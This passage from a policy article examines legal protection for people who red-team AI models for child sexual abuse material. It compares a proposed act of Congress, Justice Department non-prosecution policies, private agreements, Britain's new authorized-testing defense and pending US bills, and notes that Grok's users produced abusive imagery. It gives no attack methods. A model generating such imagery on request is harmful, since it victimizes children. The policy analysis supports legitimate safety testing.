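To resolve those doubts, Pfefferkorn proposes a short, single-purpose act of Congress that would let AI developers test their models for CSAM "without fear of being caught in a trap", as she wrote in the op-ed that Newser summarizes. She suggested to Mithani that Congress model it on the REPORT Act of May 2024, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. That law made platforms preserve their reports to NCMEC for a year, up from 90 days. Research by Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues showed that police had struggled to pursue cases under the shorter period.

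A bill that does one thing gives people fewer reasons to oppose it. Pfefferkorn has seen more ambitious bills meet opposition, including her own. The STOP CSAM Act came before Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, and both times she objected that it would discourage strong encryption, most recently in Techdirt.

Still, the REPORT Act was probably easier to pass than a safe harbor would be, because it made companies keep evidence for longer, whereas a safe harbor would let some people make images that are otherwise illegal to make. But the act does set a useful precedent. It also gave NCMEC's contractors limited protection from liability when they store and transfer CSAM for investigations, according to *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Congress has therefore already accepted that some private companies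 need legal protection to do useful work on this material.

A safe harbor for testing would have to cover more than possession, because protecting only possession is the main weakness of the existing defenses. Congress would also need to extend it to the obscenity section and decide how long testers may keep the material they make and whether their employers must report it to NCMEC.

The form of the protection also matters. Immunity would let a judge dismiss a case at the start, while an affirmative defense would help the tester only after prosecutors had charged her. A defense would therefore be much less reassuring to an engineer who fears arrest.

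### What the executive branch could do alone

Mithani describes three routes that don't need Congress. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter", a non-prosecution policy for red-teaming. The president could issue an executive order, or individual companies could reach private agreements with the department.

| Route | Whom it binds | How it ends | State charges | Civil suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
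| Act of Congress | Federal prosecutors and courts | Congress repeals it | Blocked only if Congress overrides state law | Blocked only if the act covers them |
| Non-prosecution policy | Federal prosecutors | The department withdraws it | Still possible | Still possible |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | Any president revokes it | Still possible | Still possible |
| Private agreement | The department and the company that signs | As the agreement provides | Still possible | Still possible |

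Pfefferkorn objects to relying on a policy or an executive order because the government can rescind either at any time. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. Withdrawal is especially risky for testers because federal law sets no time limit on prosecuting felonies under section 2252A. A tester who relied on a policy in 2027 could in theory be charged in 2040, long after the government had dropped it. A court might well refuse to convict someone who had reasonably relied on an official assurance, but she would have to make that argument after being charged.

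A large company with experienced lawyers might get a private agreement with the Justice Department, but the department is unlikely to negotiate with every start-up and university lab. An agreement also wouldn't stop a lawsuit from someone whose face appears in a test image. Dean Boland was sued despite his agreement with federal prosecutors.

The precedent for a non-prosecution policy comes from computer security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, which people looking for flaws in other people's systems sometimes have to do. Mithani notes that the risk of prosecution discouraged them from reporting what they found.

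In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. The policy didn't change the statute, so owners could still sue, and states could still bring charges under their own computer-crime laws.

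The department could quickly write a similar policy for AI testers, reusing much of the definition, and the policy would be useful while Congress deliberates. But nobody can give permission to make CSAM, whereas the owner of a computer can generally make access lawful by permitting it. Many companies do so by inviting researchers to look for flaws in their systems.

A well-known proposal for protecting AI researchers doesn't help much with testing for CSAM. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms of service AI companies use to deter misuse also deter good-faith research, because researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. They propose that developers promise to do neither. Such a promise would remove much of the risk from most kinds of testing. But the government decides whether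 to prosecute a federal crime, and the developer's consent is no defense, so a researcher who tests for CSAM with the developer's written permission could still go to prison.

### Who would count as a tester

If the law protects testers, some offenders will claim to be testers. Someone caught with AI-generated CSAM could say he was studying the model, and prosecutors would then have to disprove the claim or persuade a jury not to believe it. To address this problem, Pfefferkorn proposes in her interview with Mithani that immunity cover only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it.

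Police can check compliance with that rule by phone. But anyone can register a company, download an open-source model and claim to be testing it, so Congress would have to specify which companies qualify. It could also require a written test plan and a complete log, which would help guard against genuine employees who abuse their access.

Pfefferkorn says researchers outside the companies also need protection, but a rule based on employment would leave most of them out. An academic could ask the developer for a contract, and some developers would agree. But the developer would then choose who tests its model, and it could turn away anyone likely to embarrass it. If xAI has as little interest in a safer model as its critics suspect, the people with the best reason to test Grok would be the least likely to get a contract.

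The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues for outside testing on the grounds that small corporate safety teams can't evaluate the full range of risks from general-purpose models, and that nobody should take large companies at their word about misuse. The argument is sound, but it was not written with CSAM in mind. A wider pool of testers does little harm for most other risks, but each additional person testing for CSAM may create more illegal images, and someone has to judge that person's good faith. A sensible compromise would be to let outside researchers apply to a public body for approval, which is roughly what Britain has chosen.

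### Helping large technology companies

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had encountered people on Capitol Hill who feel that safer red-teaming would just help Big Tech, "and Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped." She finds this hard to reconcile with Washington's enthusiasm for freeing AI companies from regulation, though she says generating CSAM is not a good business case for innovation.

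The objection would hold if the safe harbor protected companies that release unsafe models, but a narrow version would protect only the test. The company would still be responsible for what it did afterward. Its records could make its position worse, because it would struggle to claim ignorance if it had found a failure and released the model anyway. Some companies may prefer not to have such records, and a safe harbor would not remove that reason to avoid testing.

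A safe harbor would also do nothing about the openly released models that offenders already have on their own computers.

### Arkansas and the limits of state law

Arkansas is one of the states whose laws already allow testing. Mithani notes that its law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, which protects engineers there from state prosecution but not from federal prosecution. The safe harbors that OpenAI wants from the states would have the same limit.

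State exceptions would matter more if Congress passed a safe harbor that did not override state law. A company with testers in several states would then need an exception in each of them, or have to move the testing to a state that had one.

### The British testing defense

The British government proposed a national solution on November 12, 2025, two months before Pfefferkorn's op-ed, and described the problem much as she did. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce CSAM. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), he repeated the point in the House of Lords later that month and said that testers could face prosecution if they create illegal images.

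The measure is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create a defense for people the minister has authorized to test technology. The tests can examine whether someone built a tool to make illegal material or whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says possible testers include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports CSAM online. Ministers can also authorize government staff.

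The list of offenses includes making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, which in Britain include realistic computer-made images, as well as possessing drawings and other non-photographic images. It also includes possessing AI models that offenders have adapted to produce CSAM, and manuals on child abuse. Testers could therefore examine the tools that offenders use, which an American safe harbor for companies' own models might not allow. The list also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so an authorized tester could investigate most of what Grok's users did.

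Most of the conditions have not been written yet. Regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, impose fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" without listing them. The government also planned a group of experts. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the group would work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting testers who might find the work distressing.

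The bill became law on April 29, 2026, and the two sections came into force on June 29. The sections only give ministers the power to create the defense through regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve in draft. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, and British testers can't rely on the defense until they do.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the Home Office left the details to regulations because AI changes quickly and ministers may need to authorize new testers promptly. Parliament won't vote on individual authorizations, which the memorandum treats as an administrative matter. This flexibility may be useful once the system is running, but so far it has left testers still waiting a year after the announcement.

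Child-safety groups mostly welcomed the plan. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) supported a change that would let it examine models without committing an offense if one produced criminal imagery. But Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted testing to be mandatory so that child safety would be part of product design. A defense helps only those who want to test, and a company that would rather not know what its model can produce can ignore it. Mandatory testing would address this, but Parliament would have to create the defense first, since it could hardly require a test that is a crime to run.

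Pfefferkorn does not seem to have commented publicly on the British law. It would solve two of the problems with her proposal, because an impostor would have no authorization to show, and a charity or university can get one without working for an AI company. But testers depend on a minister who can refuse them or change the terms. This makes the British system similar to the private agreements that Pfefferkorn thinks won't scale, although it is based on a statute, and a standard procedure could handle more applicants if the government assigns enough people to process them.

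### Congress in December 2026

No bill before Congress appears to protect people who test AI models for CSAM. The closest in form is the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026. It would block criminal charges and civil claims, in state and federal courts, against cloud companies that store CSAM as evidence for police and prosecutors. A company would lose this protection if it acted negligently or used the material for an unrelated purpose.

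In return, the company would have to encrypt the material, let as few employees as possible see it and keep a list of those who did. It would also need an independent security audit every year and have to notify the Justice Department within 30 days of signing a contract. An AI developer testing its own model would not qualify, because the protection depends on a contract with a law enforcement agency to handle evidence. But someone drafting a safe harbor for testers could borrow most of these conditions, and the Senate's vote suggests that protection from state charges and lawsuits is politically possible. The House Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7834* (2026), dated July 8, is also about storage for law enforcement. The bill does not appear to have become law.

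A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim aims to get known CSAM out of the data that developers use to train their models. That would be worthwhile even if it had no effect on testing, because those images show real victims. The bill would not cover an engineer who tests a finished model by asking it for a new image, and that test would still be necessary with cleaner training data.

Other bills would add to companies' duties or to the list of crimes. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require companies to assess risks such as sexual exploitation before they offer a chatbot to children, and would forbid them to knowingly or recklessly offer one that depicts CSAM. A company could do part of that assessment with lawful stand-ins, but the risk-assessment provisions don't protect an employee who tests for actual CSAM. Steptoe's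 *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, that would prohibit child pornography made with AI and had not moved beyond introduction by mid-June. Unless its sponsors added an exception, it could increase testers' legal risk.

This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters of a safe harbor will need a sponsor in the next Congress.
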